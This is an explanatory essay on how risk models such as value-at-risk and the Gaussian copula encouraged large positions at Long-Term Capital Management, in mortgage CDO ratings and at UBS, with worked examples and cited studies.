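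LTCM also ran stress tests, which estimate losses from specific disasters regardless of how likely they are. The tests covered a stock market crash, a default by Italy, a devaluation by China and the failure of Europe's plan for a single currency. LTCM set money aside in case lenders suddenly demanded more collateral, and it bought what amounted to insurance against an Italian default. After the rescue, the partners said they had relied too much on VaR and too little on stress tests. This surprised some of the risk managers who heard them, because the weaknesses of VaR were well known. Kolman adds that a simple stress test could have covered a general rush into US government bonds. Mass selling had already spread between markets in 1994, when losses on Italian, Spanish and Australian government bonds led investors to sell German ones, which were easier to sell.

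### The summer of 1998

The fund lost 16% in May and June, the first time it had lost money two months in a row. The partners decided to cut its typical daily gain or loss from $45 million to about $34 million. They sold the positions with the lowest expected returns, which tended to be the easiest to sell, rather than shrinking every position by the same proportion. The model's estimate of risk fell as planned, but it didn't account for how hard the remaining positions would be to sell. Before long the fund was gaining or losing $100 million or more a day. The lower estimate had made the partners think they had removed more risk than they had, though in this case it didn't lead them to add any.

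Other firms were selling too. On July 7, the new owner of Salomon Brothers announced that it was closing Salomon's US arbitrage desk, where Meriwether's old group had worked. The desk held many positions like LTCM's. The department assigned to sell them wasn't accountable for the losses, so it sold quickly, and prices moved against everyone with the same trades.

On August 17, Russia devalued the ruble and defaulted on its ruble debt. LTCM had little money in Russia, but other funds and banks with money there sold whatever else they could to cover their losses. Investors everywhere wanted assets that were safe and easy to sell, and LTCM had usually sold such assets short while holding riskier ones.

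On Friday, August 21, LTCM lost $550 million, its worst day so far. Nearly half the partners were out of the office that morning, according to Siconolfi, Raghavan and Pacelle of the *Wall Street Journal*. Swap spreads had never moved by more than two or three basis points in two days, and that morning they moved by 21. In LTCM's model, 15 was a typical move for a whole year. A planned merger of two technology companies, which LTCM had bet heavily would be completed, also fell through.

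In August LTCM lost $1.8 billion, or 44% of its capital. It had $2.3 billion left and still held more than $125 billion of assets, so its leverage had reached about 54 to 1 without any new borrowing. A further fall of less than 2% in the value of those assets would have wiped out its remaining capital.

LTCM could have survived even this loss. MacKenzie points out that it had about $4 billion of cash and available credit and was using only $2.1 billion of it to finance positions. The wider gaps also made its trades more attractive to anyone who could wait. The premium on Royal Dutch, for example, rose above 17% during the crisis but had disappeared by the spring of 2001.

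LTCM could not wait, because its lenders and trading partners no longer trusted it. On September 2, Meriwether wrote privately to investors to report the August loss and invite them to put in more money. The letter was on the internet within minutes. The same day, bonds that let insurers pass on the risk of hurricanes fell 20% because traders knew that LTCM owned some of them and might have to sell, even though hurricanes had not become more likely.

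Margin calls then caused much of the remaining damage. LTCM had to hand over collateral whenever its contracts lost value, and with so little trading, nobody could say exactly what those contracts were worth. Banks that expected LTCM to fail had a strong incentive to choose the plausible price least favorable to the fund and take the collateral while they could. On its stock-index options alone, this cost the fund about $1 billion, nearly half of its losses in September.

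By September 21, LTCM's capital was below $1 billion. Two days later, fourteen financial firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. The original partners and investors kept the other 10%, worth about $400 million. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the firms together but contributed no money. LTCM had estimated that its 17 largest trading partners could lose $3 billion to $5 billion if it defaulted, and a forced sale of its assets could have hurt many others. Tepper and Borowiecki (2014) found that such a sale threatened to destabilize some markets, particularly those for bank funding and stock-market volatility.

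### How much correlation explains

Correlations jumped to around 0.7 during the crisis, and the failure to allow for this was a serious error. It explains only part of the loss, though many accounts attribute the disaster to it.

With 20 equal positions, a rise in correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 makes the portfolio about 1.5 times as volatile. LTCM predicted volatility of 14.5% a year, which implies a typical monthly move of about 4.2%, so the August loss of 44% was more than ten times the typical move. The partners called it a 14-standard-deviation event, which is roughly what the observed volatility of 11% a year implies. The rise in correlation to 0.7 would increase the typical monthly move to 6.1%, and the August loss would still be seven times as large, or six times as large if the positions were perfectly correlated.

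The portfolio would have had to be 3.5 times as volatile as the model predicted for a 44% loss to be merely rare, say three times the typical move. Higher correlation accounts for a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of 2.4 must come from larger moves in individual positions, such as the one in swap spreads on August 21. The partners' safety margins were sensible but far too small for both kinds of error at once.

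### Did the model invite the risk?

In *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, Jorion (2000) argued that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history and concentrated its bets. He also criticized the fund for using the same estimated volatilities and correlations to choose positions and to measure their risk.

A small example shows why that is a problem. Two trades are equally profitable and have the same true volatility of 10, but a few years of data happen to show 8 for one and 12 for the other, so the estimates are right on average. A fund looking for the most profit per unit of risk will choose the trade that appears to have a volatility of 8. If it then enlarges the trade until the measured risk is 10, the true risk is 12.5. Such a fund tends to put its money into trades whose risk it has underestimated.

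The same process favors trades that make steady profits and occasionally lose a lot, because a few calm years make them look safe. LTCM's stock-index options fit Jorion's description. In 1997 it sold five-year options at prices that implied the US stock market would fluctuate by 20% a year or more. The market had been fluctuating by 10% to 13%, so the options looked overpriced. By September 1998 their prices implied about 30%, and LTCM had to post collateral at once on contracts that still had years to run.

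If Jorion is right, the model's low risk estimate led almost automatically to larger positions. The partners aimed for typical gains or losses of $45 million a day. If the model had estimated three times as much risk per dollar, the same target would have allowed only a third of the positions. The partners later thought that halving their core positions would not have saved the fund, but that cutting them to a quarter might have. So a better risk estimate could have come close to saving it if the partners had kept to their target. They might not have, because with a third of the positions a 25% return would have become about 8%, and they would have been under pressure to accept more risk.

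### Did lenders allow too much?

The Working Group saw excessive leverage, which lenders had failed to restrain, as the central problem. It thought LTCM's models were flawed too, but noted that the partners had good reason to borrow heavily whatever the models showed, because more leverage meant higher returns and higher fees on each dollar of capital. Scholes himself later took a similar view, as reported in *LTCM had ‘too much risk to be sustainable’ says Myron Scholes*.

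MacKenzie finds the leverage explanation nearly true by definition, like blaming a plane crash on the fact that the plane was off the ground. Leverage explains why LTCM was vulnerable but not why prices moved as they did. This is a fair point about the cause of the crisis. But the question of who allowed the risk is about vulnerability, and lenders could have limited that without predicting anything about Russia.

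On this account, the licensing effect worked mainly through outsiders. The partners may have wanted the same leverage all along, and lenders allowed it because of their reputation. Banks could have been stricter, since they tightened their terms for hedge funds after LTCM's near-collapse. But it's unclear how much they had been lenient out of trust, because the losses of that summer would have made them cautious with any borrower. The Working Group recommended more disclosure and better risk management by lenders. It was wary of a direct limit on leverage, partly because funds might respond by moving into riskier trades.

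### Did imitators bring the fund down?

MacKenzie traces the price moves to LTCM's success. Other traders heard about its profits, looked for similar opportunities and found many of the same ones. Meriwether recalled managers telling their staff, "LTCM made $2 billion last year. Can't you?" In January 1998, a new fund raised $700 million in a month from people LTCM had turned away. Hardly anyone held LTCM's whole portfolio, but its imitators together held much of it. MacKenzie calls these overlapping positions a "superportfolio".

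When prices moved the wrong way, some of these firms had to sell because their investors were leaving or because they had reached VaR limits. Others sold because their managers disliked the losses. One large British bank dropped its bet on swap spreads even though it would probably have made money by waiting. LTCM's partners had assumed instead that when a gap widened, other traders would see a bargain and buy.

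To test his account, MacKenzie looked for cases in which selling by imitators would move prices differently from a general rush to safety. One such case was swap spreads. A rush to safety should widen them everywhere, but LTCM had bet that they would narrow in the United States and Britain and widen in France, and it had made neither bet in Japan.

| Country | LTCM's position | Average spread, June–July 1998 | Average spread, September 1998 | Rise (basis points) |
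|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Bet on narrowing | 41 | 64 | 23 |
| Britain | Bet on narrowing | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| France | Bet on widening | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| Japan | Neutral | 34 | 41 | 7 |

The spreads widened most where widening hurt LTCM. Similarly, the volatility implied by stock-index option prices rose by 7 to 10 percentage points in the five markets where LTCM had sold options, and by less than 5 in Japan, where it had not. MacKenzie had price data for nine of LTCM's thirteen major positions. All nine moved as his theory predicts, and at least five moved in ways that a rush to safety can't explain.

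This is good evidence that LTCM's own positions came under special pressure, but weaker evidence that imitators were responsible. By September, traders were also deliberately moving prices against LTCM because they expected it to fail, and MacKenzie acknowledges that this would leave the same pattern. His price data came from the fund that Meriwether set up after LTCM, and many of his interviews were with LTCM's former partners, who had an interest in an explanation that placed much of the cause outside their firm. He also notes that the successor fund lost nothing in the rush to safety after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when far less money was in such trades. But that fund was smaller and less leveraged than LTCM, so its survival fits the Working Group's explanation just as well.

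MacKenzie rejects the popular idea that the partners had blind faith in their models. They had built many of the models themselves, knew the models were approximations and added safety margins. They could also find many of their trades without advanced mathematics. The Minneapolis Fed's *When Genius Failed*, a review of a book about the fund, likewise describes the fund's mistakes as large but fairly ordinary bets that went wrong. Feridun, by contrast, blames the VaR system above all. The safety margins and stress tests are evidence against blind faith, but they are consistent with a licensing effect, since people can know that an estimate is imperfect, add a margin and still take more risk than they would have without the estimate.

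If imitation was as important as MacKenzie believes, LTCM's record also encouraged risk-taking by firms that had never seen its models. An episode from Meriwether's years at Salomon shows how this could happen. Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs in the mid-1980s, told MacKenzie that less skilled traders would see Salomon buying a bond that looked barely worthwhile in their own models. They concluded that Salomon's model must show a much larger profit, and adjusted their own assumptions until they got a similar answer. After that, they could no longer use their models to check whether Salomon was wrong.

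## The Gaussian copula: how a pricing model made large mortgage exposures look safe

Long-Term Capital Management's lenders relied on the fund's reputation. A few years later, investors in securities backed by American mortgages relied on credit ratings, many of which the rating agencies calculated with versions of a formula called the Gaussian copula. The formula combines the default probabilities of many borrowers into one distribution of losses for the whole pool. With optimistic inputs, it showed almost no risk in securities that later lost, on average, more than half their principal.

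### How a pool of risky loans yields safe securities

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a security backed by a pool of loans or bonds and sold in layers, called tranches, that absorb losses in a fixed order. A bank sets up a separate legal entity, which sells the tranches to investors and uses the money to buy the pool. The lowest layer, the equity tranche, takes the first losses and pays the highest return. When losses have used it up, the mezzanine tranches above it start to lose money. The super senior tranche takes losses last.

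*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) illustrates this with two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and sells two claims of $1 each. The junior claim pays only if both bonds pay, and the senior claim fails only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the junior claim fails 19% of the time and the senior claim 1%. With three bonds and three claims, the top claim fails 0.1% of the time and the middle one 2.8%, so two-thirds of the money is in claims that are safer than the bonds themselves.

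The gain in safety depends on the bonds not defaulting together. If they always default together, the senior claim fails 10% of the time, as often as each bond does.

A bank can also repeat the process with the junior claims. Suppose it combines two junior claims, each from a separate two-bond pool and each with a 19% chance of failing, and divides them into new junior and senior claims. If all the defaults are independent, the new senior claim fails only 3.6% of the time, so it is again safer than the original bonds. Bankers call a CDO built from the tranches of other CDOs a CDO-squared.

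### The one-factor formula

Real pools contain hundreds or thousands of loans, so the bank needs a way to estimate how many will default together. The simplest version of the Gaussian copula gives each borrower i a score:

score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

M is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold, chosen so that this happens with probability p. If p is 5%, the threshold is -1.64. The correlation ρ determines how much the economy affects the score. If ρ is 0, borrowers default only through their own bad luck, and if it is 1, either all of them default or none do.

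In a very large pool, good and bad luck average out, so the share of loans that default depends only on the economy:

share defaulting = N( (N⁻¹(p) − √ρ × M) / √(1 − ρ) )

Here N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and N⁻¹ is its inverse. With p at 5% and ρ at 0.1, about 4% of the loans default in an average economy (M = 0) and 14% in a very bad one (M = -2). With ρ at 0.3, the figures are 2.5% and 26%. Higher correlation therefore means fewer defaults in ordinary years and many more in bad ones, while the long-run average stays at 5%.

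Suppose that a defaulted loan repays nothing and that the senior tranche starts to lose money when more than 20% of the loans default. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Default probability of each loan (p) | Correlation (ρ) | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 4% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 6% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 15% |

An analyst who uses the inputs in the top row concludes that the senior tranche is almost completely safe. If the inputs in the bottom row are correct, the pool's average loss is twice what the analyst expected, but the senior tranche is about 40 times as likely to lose money.

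If the loans in the example last ten years, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 is enough to move the senior tranche from near the top of the rating scale to about BBB, near the bottom of investment grade. In historical figures that Coval and colleagues take from the rating agency Fitch, 0.19% of corporate bonds rated AAA, the top rating, defaulted within ten years, compared with 3.74% of those rated BBB.

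Coval and colleagues recommend treating the inputs as uncertain. For example, an analyst who thinks the four rows of the table are equally likely should estimate the chance of a loss as the average of the four results, about 6%. Banks could sell far fewer AAA securities on that basis.

### From corporate loans to trading desks and rating agencies

*'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces the formula to the probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek. In the 1980s he worked for a firm that wanted banks to swap some of their loans for shares in a larger and more varied pool. The banks weren't interested, but the method Vasicek had devised to estimate the pool's losses circulated privately. He had almost no data on how corporate defaults were correlated, so he chose the most familiar mathematical assumption, the normal distribution. J.P. Morgan used the same framework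 in CreditMetrics, a 1997 system that simulated many economic scenarios and counted the defaults in each.

These models covered a single period and didn't show when in that period a company would default. David Li, a statistician working for a Canadian bank, found a solution in actuarial science. Actuaries knew that people tend to die sooner after losing a spouse, and some had begun to model this with copulas, functions that join separate probabilities into a joint one. Li told the *Wall Street Journal* that he saw default as the death of a company, as Whitehouse (2005) reports in *Slices of Risk*. In the Gaussian version that Li published in 2000, the probability that companies A and B both default by a given date is

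N₂( N⁻¹(F_A), N⁻¹(F_B); ρ )

where F_A and F_B are their separate probabilities of defaulting by then, and N₂ is the joint normal distribution for two variables with correlation ρ. If each company has a 5% chance of default, the chance that both default is 0.25% when ρ is 0 and about 0.7% when ρ is 0.3.

Investment banks wanted this added detail because they had begun to sell synthetic CDO tranches, contracts that copy a tranche's gains and losses without the bank owning a pool. The bank had to hedge each contract with credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, and keep adjusting the hedges for years. Simulation was too slow for this; at one bank the calculations took more than forty hours. So the banks' quants, or mathematical modelers, turned to faster versions with a single shared factor, like M above.

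In 2003 and 2004 the banks also created standardized tranches on fixed lists of companies, which many firms could trade. Traders could then run the model backward from a tranche's market price to find the correlation it implied. In the model, a pool has only one correlation, so all its tranches should have implied the same one, but they never did. The super senior tranche always implied a higher correlation than the mezzanine tranches. Some mezzanine prices fitted two correlations, and others fitted none.

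J.P. Morgan's quants proposed a fix called base correlation. They treated a tranche that covers losses from 3% to 6% as the difference between one that covers 0% to 6% and one that covers 0% to 3%, and found a correlation for each. The method could match market prices exactly, but only by assuming different correlations for the same group of companies. One quant told MacKenzie and Spears that it was "an elaborate interpolation", not a model.

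Rating agencies had simpler needs, because they analyzed each CDO only once or a few times. In 2001, Standard & Poor's introduced a program that simulated 100,000 scenarios in about two and a half minutes. Standard & Poor's didn't add Li's kind of default timing until December 2005, and Fitch kept its one-period model. The agencies therefore used methods closer to Vasicek's than to Li's to rate most of the CDOs that later failed.

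### A warning in 2005

In May 2005 a popular trade based on these models went wrong. Whitehouse describes a typical version, in which a hedge fund agreed to cover the first $10 million of losses on a synthetic CDO in return for $3.5 million upfront and $500,000 a year. The fund used the model to calculate its hedge, $20 million of protection on a safer tranche, which cost $415,000 a year. If all the companies in the pool became riskier together, the gain on the hedge would offset the loss on the risky tranche.

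On May 5, Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to below investment grade, while the outlook for most other companies hardly changed. Trouble at two companies seriously threatens the equity tranche, which takes the first losses, but not the tranches above it. Within two weeks, the upfront price of protection on the equity tranche rose from $3.5 million to about $6.5 million. A fund that had sold this protection was down nearly $3 million on paper, and its hedge recovered little of that.

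People interviewed by MacKenzie and Spears said that one large hedge fund then decided to close its position. Closing it pushed prices further against other funds with the same trade, and they tried to get out too. This was a small case of endogenous risk, like the selling that hurt Long-Term Capital Management. On some days the standard models couldn't match market prices, whatever correlation was used.

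Accounts differ on whether the funds had trusted the model too much. A banker told the *Financial Times* at the time that people had thought the models almost infallible. But a quant quoted in *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) said that nobody in the business was that stupid, since everyone knew the hedge worked only if nothing else changed. The quant is probably right about specialists, who traded correlation because it could move. But knowing that it could move didn't mean they could judge how far. One fund, GLG Credit, lost about 14.5% that month and told its investors that the market's reaction had been too improbable for its risk model to capture.

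The market soon recovered, and firms made no major change to their models. The episode could have taught them the wrong lesson about mortgages. The hedge funds lost money because implied correlation fell when two companies ran into problems specific to them, whereas investors in the safest mortgage tranches later lost money because defaults were far more correlated than the ratings had assumed.

Li gave a more general warning that year, telling Whitehouse that very few people understood the essence of the model and that the greatest danger came "when people believe everything coming out of it".

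### Why banks kept a model their quants disliked

Many of the people who used the model in banks didn't fully trust its results. MacKenzie and Spears interviewed 114 people involved in these markets, 29 of them quants. They spoke to eight of the quants before the crisis began in the summer of 2007, and five of those eight gave an opinion of the model. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth defended it as flexible and quick to compute, but admitted that it tended to underestimate extreme events. Five people are a small sample, and the trouble in 2005 may have influenced them. But their views are better evidence than the criticisms other quants made after the crash, when people had a reason to distance themselves from the model.

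The quants kept using the model because other people's decisions depended on it. Traders at different banks could negotiate a complicated deal by agreeing on a correlation, as long as they had similar models. Accountants and risk managers also used the standard model to check traders' work. Each month, a data company sent the banks a set of imaginary CDOs to price and showed them how close their answers were to the average. A bank that used a better but unusual model would appear to have the wrong prices and hedges. It might also lose money for years, because everyone else would still be setting prices with the old model. J.P. Morgan proposed base correlation but didn't use it for its own valuations until about a year later, when it switched because everyone else was using it.

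The model also affected when traders got paid. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year contract for 100 and the model values it at 95. If the accountants accept that value and consider the contract properly hedged, the bank can record the whole profit of 5 immediately, and it counts toward the trader's bonus that year. If they don't, the bank records 0.5 a year, and the trader will probably have left before most of it appears. In the early years of the market, one interviewee said, traders commonly sold deals for 100 that their bank's system valued at about 70, and a single trade could bring a profit of $20 million. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, auditors became stricter about such profits. They wanted observable inputs, and they accepted correlations that traders had derived from market prices with the standard model.

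A trader could think the model was poor and still do more deals because accountants, risk managers and other banks accepted its results, which is not how the licensing effect usually works. Better training in the model's weaknesses would not have changed this behaviour, since the traders and quants already knew many of them.

### How the ratings multiplied mortgage exposure

The trading desks that MacKenzie and Spears studied dealt mainly in corporate debt, but the largest losses came from CDOs made of mortgage securities. Many of the underlying mortgages were subprime loans, made to borrowers with weak credit. Banks had created the securities by pooling mortgages and dividing the pools into tranches, so a mortgage CDO resembled a CDO-squared from the start.

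The rating agencies analyzed these products in two steps. One group rated the mortgage bonds, and another then used those ratings to rate the CDO, treating the bonds much like companies. In 2001, for example, Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage bonds of the same type, as it did between companies in the same industry. The agencies had little data on mortgage bonds and relied largely on judgment.

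The one-factor formula shows why this was dangerous. Suppose many large mortgage pools depend on the same economy, each with p at 5% and ρ at 0.1, and each backs a thin mezzanine bond that becomes worthless if more than about 14% of the pool's loans default. This happens when M falls below -2, which has a probability of 2.3%. Since every pool has the same M, the bonds either all survive or all fail, so a CDO made entirely of them has the same 2.3% chance of losing everything.

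If an analyst instead treats the bonds like companies, each with a 2.3% chance of default and a correlation of 0.3 with the others, the same formula gives a chance of about 1 in 100 million that at least 90% of them fail. Real mortgage pools were not identical, so the true correlation between the bonds was below 1. But it was probably much higher than between companies, because each pool contained loans from many regions. Local differences averaged out within each pool, so most of the remaining risk was national, such as a general fall in house prices.

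Coval and colleagues simulated how errors grow when banks repackage tranches in this way. They built 40 CDOs from bonds with a 5% chance of default and combined the mezzanine tranches into a CDO-squared, whose own mezzanine tranche was rated AAA. When they raised the bonds' chance of default to 7.5%, that tranche fell to the lowest investment-grade rating. At 10%, it lost half its expected value, while the senior tranches of the original CDOs lost only 0.01% of theirs. In this simulation, then, pooling and slicing loans once could produce securities that withstand large errors.

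High ratings brought in more buyers, because many investment managers could buy only investment-grade securities. Under the capital rules, banks could also hold twice as much in AAA securities as in other investment-grade securities with the same capital. In 2007 about 60% of structured products worldwide had AAA ratings, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues.

Some banks designed CDOs around the rating agencies' models. Anyone could download Standard & Poor's program and check whether a planned CDO would get the ratings they wanted. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used software to search for the highest-yielding pool of bonds that would still produce a large enough AAA tranche. High yields usually mean that other investors consider a security risky. The search therefore favored bonds that were riskier than the model's estimates, much as Long-Term Capital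 Management's method favored trades whose risk it had underestimated.

CDOs took over much of the market for the riskier mortgage bonds in this way. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) identified 727 mortgage-related CDOs issued between 1999 and 2007, worth $641 billion. CDOs bought roughly 90% of the BBB-rated subprime bonds issued each year from 2002 until late 2006. They displaced the earlier buyers, who had typically examined the mortgages carefully.

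CDOs could also take on the risk of bonds they didn't own by selling credit default swaps on them. Cordell and colleagues found that, through direct purchases and swaps, about 5,500 BBB-rated subprime bonds appeared in these CDOs nearly 37,000 times, turning $64 billion of bonds into $140 billion of CDO assets. If the bonds became worthless, the CDOs would lose more than twice the bonds' original value, and part of that money would go to the buyers of the swaps. Banks could not easily sell the lower tranches of these CDOs either, and put most of them into further CDOs.

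### What the safest tranches lost

According to *Have Rating Agencies Got Off Lightly in the U.S.?*, by the consultancy Fideres, an AAA rating on mortgage CDOs issued in 2006 implied an average lifetime default probability of less than 0.01%. Half of those that Standard & Poor's had rated AAA defaulted, which was at least 5,000 times the predicted rate.

Cordell and colleagues estimated that losses of principal, including those still expected as of March 2011, would total $420 billion, or 65% of the amount issued. The senior AAA tranches lost 55% on average and the junior AAA tranches 80%. Nearly everything with a lower rating became worthless.

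These tranches had seemed well protected. In CDOs made mostly of BBB-rated subprime bonds, the tranches below the junior AAA tranche could absorb losses of about 25% of the pool. AAA-rated subprime mortgage bonds had a similar level of protection, about 23%, but against losses on the mortgages themselves. A loss of 8% on the mortgages was enough to wipe out the BBB bonds and everything built from them. In early 2007, analysts generally expected mortgage losses of 3% to 5%.

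A second or third rating gave investors little extra protection. After Cordell and colleagues allowed for other differences, AAA tranches rated by all three main agencies did about as well as those rated only by Moody's and Standard & Poor's. They think the agencies' models were too similar for their ratings to differ much in quality. But AAA tranches that paid higher interest had larger losses, so investors who asked why one AAA security paid more than another might have learned something the rating didn't show.

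The insurer American International Group (AIG) took on this risk by selling default insurance on super senior tranches, the last to lose money. Such insurance earns very little on each dollar covered. One banker suggested to MacKenzie and Spears that the model might price the risk of a super senior tranche at 0.03% a year, while investors would want about 0.10% to take it on. At those illustrative rates, insuring $1 billion would bring in $1 million a year against an expected cost of $300,000. Because the seller would put up little or no money, the remaining $700,000 would look like nearly free profit. But to earn much, the seller would have to insure a very large amount, and a 1% loss on the tranche would cost ten years of premiums.

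MacKenzie and Spears put AIG's losses on mortgage CDOs at $33 billion. AIG also had to hand over collateral as the tranches it had insured lost value, and the US government rescued it in September 2008. Citigroup lost $34 billion on mortgage CDOs, Merrill Lynch lost $26 billion, and UBS, which had kept many super senior tranches, lost $22 billion. Together, these losses equaled more than a fifth of the $520 billion of write-downs that *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) counted at banks, insurers and asset managers worldwide.

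### Did the formula cause the crash?

In the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) argued that Li's formula had been instrumental in bringing down the financial system. He said it had reduced an impossibly complicated problem to a single correlation number, which managers could understand without knowing how unreliable it was. Experts had warned about the formula's limits, but banks were making too much money to listen. Meissner notes in *Valuing CDOs with the Gaussian Copula* that the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* ran similar articles that year.

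MacKenzie and Spears agree that Gaussian copula models contributed to the crisis, but think Salmon blamed the wrong person and the wrong use. The bank desks with the most advanced versions, which owed most to Li, lost perhaps a billion dollars each. The losses large enough to destroy a global bank, $20 billion to $50 billion, came from mortgage CDOs that rating agencies had assessed with cruder models. Salmon also wrote that Li's method took its correlations from credit default swap prices during a housing boom, but for mortgage CDOs the agencies relied mostly on records of past defaults and on judgment. Salmon was right, though, that the data came from unusually good years. Subprime mortgage bonds had existed only since the 1990s, when house prices began an almost continuous rise that was accompanied by only one fairly mild recession.

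The agencies got other inputs badly wrong besides the correlations. In March 2007, an investment firm asked Fitch what would happen if house prices fell by 1% to 2% a year for an extended period. According to the firm's chief executive, whom Coval and colleagues quote, Fitch replied that its models would break down completely and that the damage might reach AA or even AAA tranches. Researchers at Lehman Brothers had found in 2005 that BBB-rated subprime bonds could face downgrades if house price growth only slowed to 5% a year.

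A better formula would not have fixed this. With p at 10% and ρ at 0.3, even the simple Gaussian formula gives a 15% chance of loss on the senior tranche in the earlier example, far too high for an AAA rating. If the analyst recognizes that all the mortgage bonds in a CDO depend on the same economy, the formula also shows that such CDOs are clearly risky. It does understate the chance of extreme joint losses and treat correlation as fixed, but for mortgage CDOs the choice of inputs probably did more harm.

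However, the formula required a precise correlation that the rating agencies had no good way to measure, so they were likely to use bad inputs. Without such a number, they would have found it harder to justify AAA ratings for so much repackaged subprime debt. Once the agencies had published their methods, banks could search for securities whose risks those methods missed.

Goldman Sachs used different inputs and did better. It estimated the risk of mortgage CDOs partly from current market prices, which can change as soon as investors worry, whereas default records change only after borrowers stop paying. Goldman began to leave the subprime market in late 2006 and bet against it. MacKenzie and Spears suspect that its method helped, but lawsuits against the bank prevented them from interviewing the people involved.

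## UBS and JPMorgan: positions that grew because the model showed little risk

The Swiss bank UBS kept adding to its mortgage positions until the middle of 2007, while Goldman Sachs was leaving the subprime market. Official investigators later examined how UBS came to hold so much, and others examined a 2012 trading loss at JPMorgan Chase. Their findings show how a low risk estimate led to a larger position, and give some idea of whether the people involved believed the estimate or merely found it useful.

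### Why UBS kept the safest tranches

The fullest public account of UBS's decisions is the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), which summarizes the regulator's investigation. UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, mostly on securities backed by US mortgages. The largest single source of loss, at about $21.7 billion, was super senior tranches, the last to take losses in a collateralized debt obligation (CDO).

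UBS's CDO desk built CDOs and sold their tranches to investors. The super senior tranches paid so little interest that few investors wanted them, so the desk kept them. The regulator concluded that by the end of the mortgage boom, the whole CDO business depended on the willingness of banks such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup to keep these tranches. UBS's managers regarded keeping them as a normal part of a successful business and didn't see the shortage of buyers as a warning.

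The desk could also profit from the tranches it kept, earning the interest on them minus the cost of funding and hedging them. Funding was cheap because UBS had an AA+ credit rating and lent the money it borrowed to all its trading businesses on the same favorable terms, whatever they did with it. Like AIG, which insured such tranches for tiny premiums, the desk needed an enormous position to earn a noticeable profit. By the time the crisis began, UBS held about $50 billion of these tranches.

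### How two hedges made the tranches look covered

In a negative basis trade, which UBS called NegBasis, the bank bought insurance on an individual tranche. The trade is profitable if the insurance costs less than the extra interest the tranche pays. The sellers included monolines, insurers that specialize in guaranteeing bonds. A monoline that has insured many mortgage CDOs is most likely to fail when those CDOs lose value, which is when UBS would need it to pay. UBS relied mainly on its own internal ratings of these insurers and did not account for this connection.

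The other hedge, AMPS, covered a portfolio of tranches, but only for losses up to 2% to 4% of the portfolio's value. UBS told its shareholders in 2008 that past price movements had suggested this would be enough to cover any loss. Suppose UBS held $1 billion of super senior tranches with AMPS protection on the first 3%. The hedge would fully cover a 2% loss, but if the tranches lost 40%, or $400 million, it would pay only $30 million and UBS would lose the other $370 million.

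UBS's reports to senior managers showed positions after subtracting hedges and treated a position with AMPS protection as fully hedged, so the $1 billion in the example would not have appeared in them. UBS wrote down about 43% of the $50 billion it had held in super senior tranches.

The hedges also made creating more CDOs seem prudent. The desk held bonds without a hedge while it was collecting them for a new CDO. Once the CDO was complete, the desk sold the lower tranches and hedged the top one. Managers concluded that each completed CDO improved the bank's risk position, even though it left UBS with another tranche that it couldn't easily sell. The approval process for an AMPS hedge began only after the desk had acquired the tranche, so refusing the hedge would have left the bank with an unhedged position.

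### What value-at-risk and the stress tests showed

UBS's risk controllers relied heavily on the tranches' AAA ratings. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that they viewed the positions as "VaR neutral", meaning that adding more made practically no difference to the bank's value-at-risk (VaR). A rule that ties capital to VaR does not limit a position whose measured VaR is zero. A cap on the tranches' face value would have limited the positions regardless of their estimated risk, but most of UBS's business lines had no such cap.

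UBS's top executives relied mainly on stress tests, which could have caught what VaR missed. But the bank based the tests on historical statistics, and staff had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a summary of the bank's own account to shareholders, both VaR and the stress tests drew on five years of fairly steady growth. UBS also failed to analyze risks specific to the housing market. The stress tests therefore repeated much of VaR's error, although executives could reasonably have thought they had two separate checks.

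UBS's CDO desk was also convinced that it could sell its $50 billion of tranches at short notice or buy more protection on them. A separate department that managed the bank's emergency cash had invested some of it in AAA-rated securities, which it expected to be able to sell within a month at an acceptable price. It could not, and UBS wrote down almost $2 billion on them.

UBS's senior managers had no single figure for the bank's subprime positions. In August 2007, the bank had 173.8 billion Swiss francs in positions that would lose money if the US mortgage market fell, and 66.1 billion in positions that would gain. Even if the second group had offset the first franc for franc, more than 100 billion francs would have remained exposed.

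A limit on total assets would have restrained this growth even if nobody had recognized the danger in the tranches. UBS had never treated the size of its balance sheet as an important measure of risk. Senior managers had discussed limits since 2005, but a risk committee rejected hard limits in March 2007, and the bank introduced them only in the middle of that year. In the second quarter, the desk added more super senior tranches. The managers responsible considered asking for higher risk limits so it could hold more.

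### The risks UBS refused

Over the same years, UBS was cautious about risks that its managers could see. Its board had set ambitious profit targets for the investment bank but kept the group's appetite for risk conservative. Executives repeatedly turned down requests for higher risk limits and for deals in leveraged finance (lending to companies that already have a lot of debt).

This case comes closer than Long-Term Capital Management to the comparison needed to establish a licensing effect, the extra risk people take because they trust a low estimate. The same leaders, under the same pressure to grow, refused business they considered risky but allowed a huge position in something they thought was almost risk-free. If they had cared only about profit, they would probably have approved more of the risky loans too.

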